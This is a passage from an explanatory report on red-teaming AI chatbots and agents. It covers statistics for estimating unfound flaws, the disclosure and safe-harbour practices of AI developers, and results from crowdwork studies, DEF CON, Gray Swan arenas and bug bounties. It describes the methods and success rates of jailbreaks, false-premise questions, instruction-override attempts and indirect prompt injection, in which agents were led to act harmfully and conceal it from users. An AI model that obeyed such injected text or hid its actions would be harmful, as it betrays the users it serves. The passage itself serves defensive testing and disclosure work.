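This method is called capture-recapture, after the way ecologists estimate animal numbers by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a later catch. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version for software, in which one team reviews the code and leaves the faults in place for a second team to find. The estimate applies only while the code stays the same, which is another reason for the bank to keep the model version fixed.

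Shared habits make the estimate too low. Two teams of security specialists may both try the obvious attacks on account data and both ignore customers who write in a second language. Their lists will overlap heavily, which lowers the estimate of how many flaws are left. With 20 flaws in common instead of 12, the estimated total would be 60, with only 10 unseen. Teams with very different skills can make the estimate too high, since a debt adviser and an automated attacker may find almost none of the same flaws even when few remain.

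The estimate is also sensitive to luck. Four more flaws in common would reduce the total from 100 to 75, and four fewer would raise it to 150. The bank's five testers will probably produce shorter lists and even rougher estimates. If they try it, they should work in two groups that don't share notes until they exchange findings on day 8. They also need to agree on what counts as the same flaw.

A single team can estimate the chance that the next conversation will reveal a new kind of failure by using the Good-Turing method, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies to a different problem. The team divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of conversations. If six kinds each appeared once in 300 conversations, the chance is about 6 ÷ 300, or 2%. This only works if the conversations are a random sample of what customers will ask, so the testers' deliberate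 attacks don't qualify.

If the bank checks this estimate every evening and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough, it is more likely to stop on a day when the estimate is low by chance. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) develop an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it. The developer still has to define a "new" failure. One of the paper's suggestions, which would suit the bank well, is to count a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not prevent it.

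### How serious is it?

Security teams often rate vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives a score from 0 to 10 based on features such as how difficult the attack is and how much it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. The system suits conventional software faults better than a failure that occurs in one conversation in fifty, or bad advice to a customer in debt.

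CAISI's experiments show why a tester should record how often a failure happens separately from how much harm it does. The 57% average covered five very different tasks, from sending an innocuous email to stealing and deleting a user's files, so it obscured how often each one worked and how much harm it could do. Stealing large amounts of data seldom worked but would be very damaging. Getting the agent to run a malicious program worked often and could open the way to many other attacks.

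The bank's ranking, with invented rates, might look like this:

| Flaw | Rate | Who might cause it | Harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger sees a customer's balance | 1 in 1,000 attempts | A fraudster who can keep trying | Serious and impossible to undo | Delay the launch |
| The chatbot invents a waiver for joint accounts | 15% of fee questions | Any honest customer | The bank can refund the money, but many customers may rely on the promise | Delay the launch |
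| The chatbot swears | 1 in 20 attempts | Only a customer who tries to make it swear | Mild embarrassment | Fix after launch |

A single combined score could get this order wrong. If the bank multiplied each rate by a harm score from 1 to 10, the balance flaw would score 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 and swearing would score 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Yet a fraudster with 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of seeing a stranger's balance. The rate needs to reflect how often people will try as well as how often each attempt works.

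### Testing the fix

After the product team corrects the joint-account fault, the testers repeat the 60 questions that revealed it. If all the replies are correct, the failure rate could still be as high as 4.9%. That is clearly better than 15%, but the bank would need about 300 replies, all correct, to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

Small improvements are much harder to demonstrate. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A company that runs a few hundred prompts before and after a fix can't show that it has halved a rare failure.

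The 60 questions then become a regression test, which the bank reruns whenever the developer updates the model or anyone changes the chatbot's instructions. The bank should hide some other wordings from the engineers, who may otherwise write an instruction that handles only the 60 known questions. The test should also include ordinary questions that the chatbot used to answer correctly, in case the fix has made it refuse to discuss fees at all.

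Old attacks are a poor test of whether a fix will stop a determined adversary. When Anthropic upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the new version was much more resistant to known hijacking attacks, and the strongest of them succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then designed attacks for the upgraded model using one set of tasks and tested them on a separate set, and the success rate rose to 81%. The bank's fraud investigator should therefore have a day or two to attack the repaired chatbot in new ways before the head of risk approves the launch.

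### When a test finds nothing

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a web browser failed in all 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar ones. Attacks on the same model succeeded in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios when it ran without extra safeguards.

Kaur argues that a clean result can still be strong evidence when the failure would be fairly common. A clean run of 520 independent prompts is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%. It is only about 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so the bank learns almost nothing from it about which of those two rates is right. With a failure rate of one in 10,000, a test of that size would come out clean about 95% of the time.

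The limit also applies only to the kind of prompts the testers used. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another far more than they resembled the queries. Real attacks might look more like the test prompts, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against. The bank's scripts have the same weakness if its staff wrote them all.

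A clean report may also come from a team that isn't good at finding flaws. The bank can check this by planting known flaws in some copies of the chatbot. If a team reports failures in 90% of faulty copies and 10% of sound ones, a clean report is nine times as likely for a sound copy as for a faulty one. If it instead reports failures in 85% of sound copies, perhaps because it objects to harmless replies, a clean report is only 1.5 times as likely for a sound copy.

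For very rare and very serious harms, no practical number of prompts will be enough, and Kaur advises developers to say so and rely on other kinds of evidence. For the harm the bank fears most, its engineers can get such evidence by inspecting the account software's login check, which works the same way whatever the chatbot outputs.

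## Reporting flaws and protecting the people who find them

The bank's own testers can check the rules of engagement to see whom to call when they find a flaw, but an outsider has no such document. Suppose a researcher who is also a customer notices that a certain style of request makes the bank's chatbot ignore its policy and promise refunds. She finds that it also works on two other companies' chatbots, which are built on other developers' models. She has to decide whom to tell, what to send them and how long to keep quiet, and she may worry that one of the companies will sue her.

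### How disclosure works in software

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can follow a routine called coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately to the people who can fix it and agreeing with them on a date to make it public.

A researcher's report describes the fault and how to reproduce it. The vendor reproduces the fault, judges how serious it is and writes a patch. On the agreed date, the vendor releases the patch with a public notice, usually under a CVE number. If the vendor doesn't reply, the researcher can ask a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, for help. She can also set a deadline, often 90 days, and publish the details when it passes.

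A disclosure deadline gives the vendor time to fix a flaw but stops it from ignoring the researcher forever. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that outside disclosure greatly sped up the release of patches. US civilian agencies must now have a disclosure policy, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have a disclosure process.

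A flaw that several vendors share is harder to handle, because the first vendor to publish a patch reveals the flaw to anyone who wants to attack the other vendors' customers. A coordinator therefore tries to get all the vendors ready to publish their patches on the same day.

### What changes with AI models

The researcher's flaw is one of these shared flaws, which are common in AI because an attack that works on one model often works on similar ones. If she tells only the bank, the other companies will stay exposed, as Google's users did when researchers told only OpenAI about the training-data flaw described earlier. She can't easily work out whom else to warn. Companies often build a model into a product without announcing it, so nobody has a full list of the products at risk.

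Like many weaknesses in AI models, the flaw may also never be completely fixed, so there may be no safe version to release on an agreed date. Because the model runs on the developer's computers, its behaviour can change without notice. If the attack stops working next week, the researcher won't know whether someone fixed the flaw or she was just unlucky.

Some companies don't accept reports of such flaws. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 36% had no reporting channel, though among companies that supply models the figure was 8%. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI weaknesses. Those that did always accepted reports of one customer reaching another's data, a familiar security failure. But eight of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks excluded them, and six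 of the seven that mentioned hallucinations (facts invented by a model) excluded those.

Google rejected jailbreaks partly on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing every one may be infeasible. Meta excluded problems that researchers can't consistently reproduce. These are fair reasons not to pay a reward, but weaker reasons not to want the report, since a company that can't fix a flaw may still be able to limit the damage. The bank, for instance, could require staff to approve every refund.

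### Three proposals

*Position* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting AI flaws that borrows from software security. The paper has 34 authors from fields including machine learning, law and security.

They want researchers to use a standard report and follow published rules of engagement. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, two of them, Longpre and Appel, list what a report should contain: the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policy it violates, and tags that help the recipient set priorities. If the flaw is in a model's replies, the report should also state how often the bad reply appears. The bank's researcher would therefore send much the same record as the bank's testers made for the invented fee waiver, including the failed attempts.

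The authors also want developers to run disclosure programmes that accept reports of safety problems as well as security ones. These programmes should include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and within stated rules. Longpre and Appel add that researchers should be able to stay anonymous and still answer the developer's questions while it works on a fix. An ordinary company email address doesn't support that well.

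For flaws that affect several companies, they propose a shared AI Disclosure Coordination Center. It would pass each report to the developers, app makers, hosting services and government agencies concerned, and to the public after a delay. It would also set the delay for sensitive flaws and handle requests to extend it. Majumdar and colleagues support the idea and describe how tags could direct the reports. For example, Meta could subscribe to every report tagged with one of its Llama models, and a government agency to every report tagged as a cybersecurity risk.

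A standard report is the easiest of these changes because researchers can start using one without permission. The centre would be the hardest because it would need funding and the trust of competing companies, and its collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Some of the people proposing these changes work for HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run disclosure programmes for other organisations, so they have an interest in the outcome. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, but the case for them rests mostly on experience with software.

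Customers can also put pressure on developers. According to Johnson, a co-author at the Knight First Amendment Institute, the paper urges governments to prioritize buying AI systems that are open to outside evaluation. The bank could do the same and require in its contract that the developer accept reports from the public.

### The legal risks

The researcher's most immediate risk comes from the terms of service she accepted for each chatbot. These may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and Longpre and Appel warn that a broad reading of them can deter research. Good evidence has to show how often a chatbot fails, so she has to ask it dozens of questions, and she would probably use a script to send them. The company could treat that as a breach of its terms and close her account without going to court. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre,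 2024) argues that the implied threat of a ban discourages safety research.

Computer-misuse laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punish people who access a computer system without authorisation. In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer bring charges under that act for good-faith security research. But according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, thinks the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Checking whether a chatbot gives harmful advice to people in debt may not count as security research, whereas looking for a way into the account database clearly does. The policy also covers only criminal charges, so a company could still sue.

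Copyright law is a third concern. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office grants limited exemptions for research, and campaigners have asked for one that covers AI research. It is unclear whether a safeguard that makes a model refuse a request counts as a lock.

A safe harbour can remove much of this risk, and a company can offer one without a new law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that developers publish explicit permission to test and a promise not to retaliate. To be protected, researchers would have to follow the disclosed rules, report responsibly and avoid taking or misusing sensitive data. In a dispute, they would have to show that they had done so.

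Much then depends on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In January 2026, HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies on its platform can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Under its *Safe Harbor* guidance, the company should not be the only judge of good faith, and it can't withdraw the protection afterwards. Companies that adopt the safe harbour also commit to supporting researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorised work. New programmes get HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research by default but must switch on the AI version themselves.

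### What developers promise today

In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer of foundation models (large models that others build on) offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Developers have since widened some of their programmes, but protection remains uneven.

In 2024, OpenAI promised safe harbour for research on its models' behaviour that followed its policy, though it generally didn't pay for those reports. In March 2026, it opened a separate programme, the *Safety Bug Bounty*, for safety problems that aren't security vulnerabilities. The programme excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine, but may accept other flaws that lead directly to user harm and that OpenAI can take definite steps to fix.

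Anthropic's bug bounty covers its infrastructure and code, but excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which it asks researchers to report by email instead. However, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* lists red teaming and adversarial testing of its models as out of scope. This leaves it unclear whether researchers may look for the jailbreaks they are asked to report. Anthropic generally presumes that researchers who follow its bug bounty policy are acting in good faith, but it reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide whether they are, a practice HackerOne advises against.

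Other companies limit the promise to security. IBM (2025) protects good-faith testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability". This wording might not cover a researcher who showed that an IBM chatbot gave biased answers.

Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI weaknesses and 18% of those that didn't. These figures include safe-harbour clauses of any kind, so they probably overstate how many companies protect safety research. Of the promises described here, OpenAI's 2024 wording is closest to what the bank's researcher needs.

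Even a generous promise from the bank wouldn't bind the developer of the model, or the two other companies whose chatbots she tried. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, partly solves this problem. Before it sends details of a report to another affected company, it tells the researcher and gets that company to promise not to take legal action against her. It reveals her identity only with her written permission. If the bank adopted these rules, it could warn the developer without exposing her.

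### FLARE-AI

A researcher with legal protection still has to find the right forms. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and nine had a route to public disclosure. Eight had some process for sharing reports with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

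The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. A short form suits the researcher, but it may leave the developer unable to reproduce the problem. Developers said they need to know the model's version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms collected only the model's name or left the rest to free text. Only two included a question about whether the reporter had already made the problem public or was about to, although recipients need this to decide what to handle first. Only one gave guidance on reports involving sexual images of children, which may be illegal to submit.

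Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted fewer questions, and people who receive reports wanted more. The resulting tool, the free FLARE-AI website mentioned earlier, is a compromise. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. A "yes" to the last question stops the submission and directs the user to the proper authorities. The other answers determine which of up to 30 fields appear, and only six are required.

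The researcher can download her finished report without leaving a copy on the website, or send it to several recipients at once. The software suggests recipients based on the systems she names. Her report could reach the developers of all three models, but she would probably have to write to the bank herself.

Adoption was still early when the paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Several of the organisations consulted had committed to connecting their own systems to the tool. Security researchers had also tried prototypes on real flaws they had found earlier, which led to changes in the form. But the paper gives no figures for reports sent or flaws fixed, and it leaves the effect on reporting rates and repair times to later work. The tool makes a report easier to send, but a developer can still ignore it, as it could an email.

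### Sorting the reports

The people who receive a report first triage it by trying to reproduce the flaw, checking whether someone else has already reported it, and judging how much harm it could do.

Duplicate reports are harder to recognise when they describe AI flaws. Security researchers told the FLARE-AI team that reports of the same flaw with slightly different prompts could flood a reporting system. Making flaws easier to report would worsen this problem. The researchers suggested using software to compare the meaning of reports instead of looking for exact matches.

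Some companies are considering using language models for the next step, judging severity. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested how well this works. They collected 4,281 public bug bounty reports, set aside 240 on which the vendor and researcher had agreed on a severity score, and asked eight models to score those 240. They trained four small models on the other reports.

Without extra training, the best results matched the agreed level (none, low, medium, high or critical) for just under 50% of the reports. A program that always answered "medium" would have been right 39% of the time. Extra training raised the best result to 56%, but Feng and colleagues chose the training settings using the same 240 reports, so that figure is probably too high.

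The models mostly erred by overrating severity. Under every method of prompting without extra training, they scored at least 45% of the reports too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly identified more than one of the 25 low-severity reports as low severity. If a company sorted its queue by these scores, minor problems could take engineers' time away from urgent ones.

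Feng and colleagues traced part of the exaggeration to how researchers write their reports, which often mention what a flaw "could lead to". The models treated that possibility as if it had happened. The team also tried a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on only four reports. One of these showed that a user could change an account's email address without entering a password. The model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, although the report did not include this claim, and gave a score of 6.1 out of 10. The score fell to 4.2 when the same report had separate fields for evidence and for claims.

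One published score for that flaw was 8.1 and another was 3.5, and published scores disagreed on three of the four reports. It is hard to say which score was right, so some of the models' apparent errors may be defensible. Most of the eight models in the main test are also old, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current ones. The reports also described software vulnerabilities, which suit the scoring system better than a chatbot's bad advice does.

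Feng and colleagues suggest calculating the score with a separate program, so that the model can't make arithmetic mistakes. They also want a person to review any high rating that depends on a speculative chain of events or on missing information. The bank could go further and let a model group similar reports while its staff decide how serious they are. It should choose that model carefully, because unpublished reports explain how to exploit flaws that nobody has fixed.

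### When to publish

The argument for publishing early is that people can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about. Once it is public, other companies could check their own chatbots, and customers could treat a promised refund with suspicion. Publicity also puts pressure on a slow developer. Secrecy protects people less over time, since someone else may find the same flaw. If the chance of rediscovery were 10% a month, the cumulative chance would reach 27% after three months and 72% after a year.

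The argument for delaying publication is that defenders need time to respond, while anyone can copy a published jailbreak and use it the same day, perhaps against several companies' models. The damage may last longest with open models, because developers can't recall downloaded copies.

Delaying publication of a flaw is therefore worthwhile only while someone is using the time to address it. In software, researchers usually wait for a patch, but a flaw with no complete fix may never reach that point. The researcher needs a fixed publication date, which she might postpone if the developer shows that its work is reducing the failure rate. CyberScoop quotes terms in which Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

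She can also disclose that the flaw exists before she publishes the method, or without ever publishing it. Customers need to know which chatbots make false promises and how often, but they don't need the wording that causes them. Even this is risky, because a skilled attacker might work out the method from a general description. If a flaw could help someone build a biological weapon, the method should probably stay secret permanently.

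Secrecy can go too far even when it keeps dangerous text private. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which looks for jailbreaks on dangerous biology questions, has a confidentiality agreement that covers participants' findings and communications as well as their prompts. The agreement could prevent a participant from telling the public that a serious flaw remains unfixed.

For the refund flaw, a reasonable timetable might look like this:

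| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher stops testing once she has enough trials to estimate the failure rate. She sends the record to the bank, the other two companies and the three developers, and proposes to publish in 90 days. |
| 3 | The bank names a contact and confirms in writing that it won't take legal action. It asks its developer for the same commitment. |
| 10 | The bank's testers reproduce the flaw. Until there is a better fix, a member of staff must approve every refund. |
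| 45 | Each developer reports its progress. The researcher repeats her tests with the original wording and with new ones. |
| 90 | She publishes which chatbots had the flaw and how often each failed before and after the changes, but leaves out the prompts. The companies credit her if she wishes. |
| 180 | She and the developers decide whether other researchers need the method, and whether to share it privately or publish it. |

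## What public competitions and bounties have found

The researcher who found the refund flaw did so uninvited. Companies and governments also invite outsiders in large numbers to look for flaws, and pay them wages, prizes or a fee for each valid report. The form of payment affects what people look for, and therefore what they find.

| Design | Who takes part | What earns a reward | Where that steers the search |
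|---|---|---|---|
| Paid crowdwork | People who do small online tasks for money | Each completed batch of conversations | Towards anything quick to repeat |
| Live event | Conference visitors and invited guests, often for less than an hour | Points for each solved challenge, and prizes for the top few | Towards challenges that people can solve in one sitting |
| Online arena | Hobbyists and professionals anywhere, for several weeks | Cash prizes and a place on a leaderboard | Towards attacks that work again on other models and tasks |
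| Timed bounty | Often specialists the company has vetted | A large sum for one specified result | Deep into one problem |
| Standing programme | Mostly security researchers | Each new and valid report, with more for greater damage | Towards faults the company can reproduce and fix |

### Wages for crowdworkers

Anthropic published an early and unusually detailed account of red teaming by paid crowdworkers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The company hired 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to chat with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. At each turn, the workers saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of each conversation, they rated their own success from 0 to 4. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations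 and could finish at least ten conversations an hour.

The crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks and considered about 35% of them successful. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types showed no clear trend with size. The models are long obsolete, but the study's findings about crowds are still useful.

About 50 of the crowdworkers in Anthropic's red-teaming study produced some 80% of the attacks. Some of them reused one request for an insult, changing only the group and the first letter, because they earned more by finishing more tasks. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data.

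Ganguli and colleagues checked whether the most prolific and most skilled workers had distorted the comparison between models, and found that the main results held. So the skew probably distorted the range of harms the crowd explored more than the ranking of the models.

Ganguli and colleagues also had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the conversations again. The reviewers' agreement with the original workers on whether an attack had succeeded was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was limited partly because the researchers had deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

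### Points at a hacker conference

The 2023 competition at DEF CON offered 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to invent a law. According to *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' slides of early results, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations in two and a half days. They submitted 6,384 conversations for judging, and the judges accepted 2,702, or 42%, although the slides list 45%. The top three scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

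The organisers' full report came out the following year. According to ITPro Today's account of it, *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses*, judges accepted 76% of submissions for faulty maths and 61% for made-up geography, but only 20% of those meant to get a model to excuse human rights violations. A familiar trick, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question based on a false claim worked far better, because the models tended to accept the claim and elaborate on it.

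Contestants submitted a conversation only when they believed they had succeeded, so the 76% figure, for example, does not mean that a model got 76% of its sums wrong. Accepted submissions made up about 15% of all conversations. The results also cannot be used to rank the companies. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes the organisers' explanation that the data carried no vendor labels, and that some vendors had supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection.

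The finding about false claims is probably the most valuable, because honest users can accidentally do what the contestants did on purpose. For example, a customer might ask her bank's chatbot when her fee waiver will arrive, wrongly believing that she is owed one. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, one of the organising groups, similarly thinks companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe.

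### Arenas for AI agents

Online arenas run for longer and produce far more attempts. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a month-long challenge in which people tried to make AI agents take 44 specified harmful actions. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes across 22 models, and paid $171,800 in prizes. That is less than $3 per successful attack, not counting the cost of running the event. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the arena as a continuous process in which the organisers update the leaderboards live and add contestants' attacks to benchmarks for later models.

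A second competition tested attacks that hide instructions in emails, web pages and code files. To succeed, a contestant usually had to make the agent do something harmful and not reveal this in its final reply to the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people competing for a $40,000 prize pool made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Government institutes in the UK and the US took part, as did several developers.

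Unlike most real attackers, the contestants could read the agent's whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. An attacker who can adapt over several turns might do better.

A count of successful attacks is also a poor measure of how many different weaknesses the contestants found. One contestant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A sponsor paying a fixed amount for each success would have paid 63 times for what was arguably one discovery.

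The researchers ran a sample of winning attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten the most resistant model worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while attacks that had beaten the least resistant models rarely worked on the most resistant ones. An organiser who wants to learn about flaws that many products share should therefore pay more for success against a resistant model.

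Gray Swan now repeats the competition with new scenarios, so that developers can't simply train their models on the old ones. The competition ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty on agents as companies deploy them, which it calls the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind to date.

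### What developers pay for

Google began paying for reports of flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the first year brought more than 140 reports and $50,000 in rewards, or roughly $360 a report. About one report in six led a product team to act on the problem, close to the rate in Google's other bounty programmes.

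About two years later, Google launched a dedicated AI programme with larger rewards, of up to $30,000 for outstanding reports, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. SecurityWeek reported that the highest basic reward, $20,000, is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a leading product such as Search or Gemini. Hallucinations and other problems with a model's content earn nothing.

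Google also invites selected researchers to short live events. VPN Central's *Google bug bounty payouts hit record $17 million in 2025*, citing Google, reported that one AI event in Tokyo brought in more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000. That is roughly $5,700 a report, about 16 times what Google paid per report in the first year of its open programme. The comparison is loose because the rules and rewards had changed in the meantime, but it suggests that a small group of specialists with a clear target can produce reports that a company values highly.

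OpenAI runs both standing and timed bounties. In its standing programme for safety problems, OpenAI (2026) accepts attacks that hijack another person's agent only if they work at least half the time. This saves its staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes some dangerous flaws. An attack that works once in ten attempts doesn't qualify, yet someone who tried it on ten people would have about a 65% chance of hijacking at least one of their agents.

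OpenAI's timed bounties have concentrated on biology. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2025) offered $25,000 for the first single jailbreak that got a model to answer all ten dangerous questions, and $10,000 for the first team to do so using several jailbreaks. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a later round into a standing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants must describe their experience and sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prizes, so outsiders can't use it to judge how well the safeguards had held up.

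Under rules like Google's, a researcher who used a chatbot to access another customer's balance could expect a reward, but one who showed that the chatbot tells honest customers about fee waivers that don't exist probably couldn't. A company that relies only on a standing bounty will therefore hear much less about false answers like these than about data leaks.

### Do enough eyes find every bug?

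The programmer Eric Raymond wrote of open-source software that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people examine the code, every fault will be obvious to somebody. The best-known counterexample is Heartbleed, a severe bug in open-source software. Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* puts the share of secure websites affected at about 18%. Anyone could have read the code, but evidently too few people did, and a bounty is one way to pay more people to read it.

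In *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?* (*Journal of Cybersecurity*, 2017), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues tested Raymond's claim using the rewards paid by 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne. They found that the number of bugs in a programme grew slightly faster than the number of researchers, roughly as that number to the power of 1.10. Twice as many researchers went with about 2.1 times as many bugs.

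Each researcher, however, soon ran out of bugs to find. Maillart and colleagues measured a researcher's expected payoff from reaching a *k*th bug in one programme as the chance of getting that far multiplied by the total reward up to that point:

*k*^(−1.85) × *k*^(1.40) = *k*^(−0.45)

Within a single programme, the total reward for a tenth bug is about 25 times the reward for the first, but the chance of finding a tenth is only about one-seventieth as high, so the expected payoff falls to roughly a third. Across all the programmes a researcher worked on, the expected payoff instead rose slowly, as *k*^0.19, where *k* is the number of bugs found. Researchers therefore have an incentive to find a few bugs in one programme and then move to another.

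Discoveries peaked soon after a programme opened and then declined. A year later, the typical weekly number was about a fifth of the number in the first week. New programmes also drew researchers away from old ones. In the simplest version of the statistical model, each new launch was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month.

Maillart and colleagues explain this pattern by the limits of any one person's skills and ways of thinking. Someone new to the software tries things nobody else has tried, finds the faults this reveals, and then gets stuck. They advise companies to focus on recruiting new researchers rather than retaining those who have already done well, and to advertise major updates, which give people something new to examine.

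The evidence for large crowds has a weakness because the data consist of rewards, which probably leave out people who searched and found nothing. If researchers are counted only when they find a bug, programmes with more researchers will have more bugs almost by definition. This doesn't affect the evidence that individuals run out of bugs, which is the more useful result for anyone planning a bounty. The study had no data on how long people spent searching, so it can't show whether they stopped because the bugs had become too hard to find or because another programme paid better.

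Neither result supports the word "all" in Raymond's claim. Maillart and colleagues expect that people will always find more vulnerabilities if someone pays for the search.

For language models, the claim is weaker still, because people can often get around a fix by rewording the attack. In the competition on hidden instructions, successes rose roughly in line with attempts and showed no sign of levelling off. But newcomers may matter just as much, because none of the other 463 contestants contributed to the 63 attacks that worked so widely.

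### Common failures and what helps

Duplicate reports complicate payment as well as triage. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, but has found it hard to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies from their results, but this leaves in copies with a single word changed. The bank could instead pay once for each fix, so that ten reported attacks count as one flaw if a single change to the chatbot's instructions would stop them all.

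AI tools have greatly increased the number of reports that bounty programmes have to review. In 2026, the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of flaws in widely used open-source software, stopped accepting submissions because it had received so many AI-generated reports, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Google responded to the same problem by asking for short reports that contain little more than what is needed to reproduce the bug. It also cut some individual rewards, though SecurityWeek reported that Google expects to pay more in total than the record $17.1 million it paid across all its programmes in 2025.

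This kind of proof works less well for language models. When Google's staff can't reproduce an AI flaw, they don't know whether the report is wrong, whether they made a mistake, or whether the failure happens only once in a hundred attempts. Bounty claims therefore need to record failed attempts, like any other report of an AI flaw.

Contestants also concentrate on the most appealing targets. At DEF CON in 2023, the hidden credit card number attracted 2,350 conversations, while false information about citizens' rights attracted 275, though such information could harm a voter or a defendant. Organisers can change this by offering larger prizes for neglected challenges and smaller ones for solved challenges. They can also control what contestants see first. Gray Swan gave the models random names and a different order for each contestant, and most models ended up with between 130 and 160 attackers.

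Points and leaderboards can reward showmanship over useful findings. A DEF CON contestant could earn points for a failure that happened once, without evidence that it would happen again. The 2024 event, which tested an open model called OLMo, paid for written flaw reports instead, as McGregor and colleagues describe. CSET considered its emphasis on process and rigour a step in the right direction. Some organisers would reply that a lively event has another purpose, teaching the public how these systems fail, which Singh and colleagues take seriously. That is a fair defence, provided that the organisers don't also present the event as a thorough test of the models.

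Participants are seldom typical of the system's future users. Two-thirds of the Anthropic crowdworkers who answered a survey had a degree, about twice the national share. The DEF CON organisers tried to widen their crowd by flying in 220 students, most of whom probably wouldn't have attended a hacker conference in Las Vegas otherwise. Business Wire published the organisers' announcement of the event's results, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

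Some competitions have extended red teaming beyond the West. Singapore's government held a challenge in November 2024 because most red teaming had a Western focus, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024). *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) describes a competition on image generators whose second round sought out communities in sub-Saharan Africa. The software bounty data give a reason to expect new kinds of people to find new kinds of flaw, but a direct test on AI models would be more convincing.

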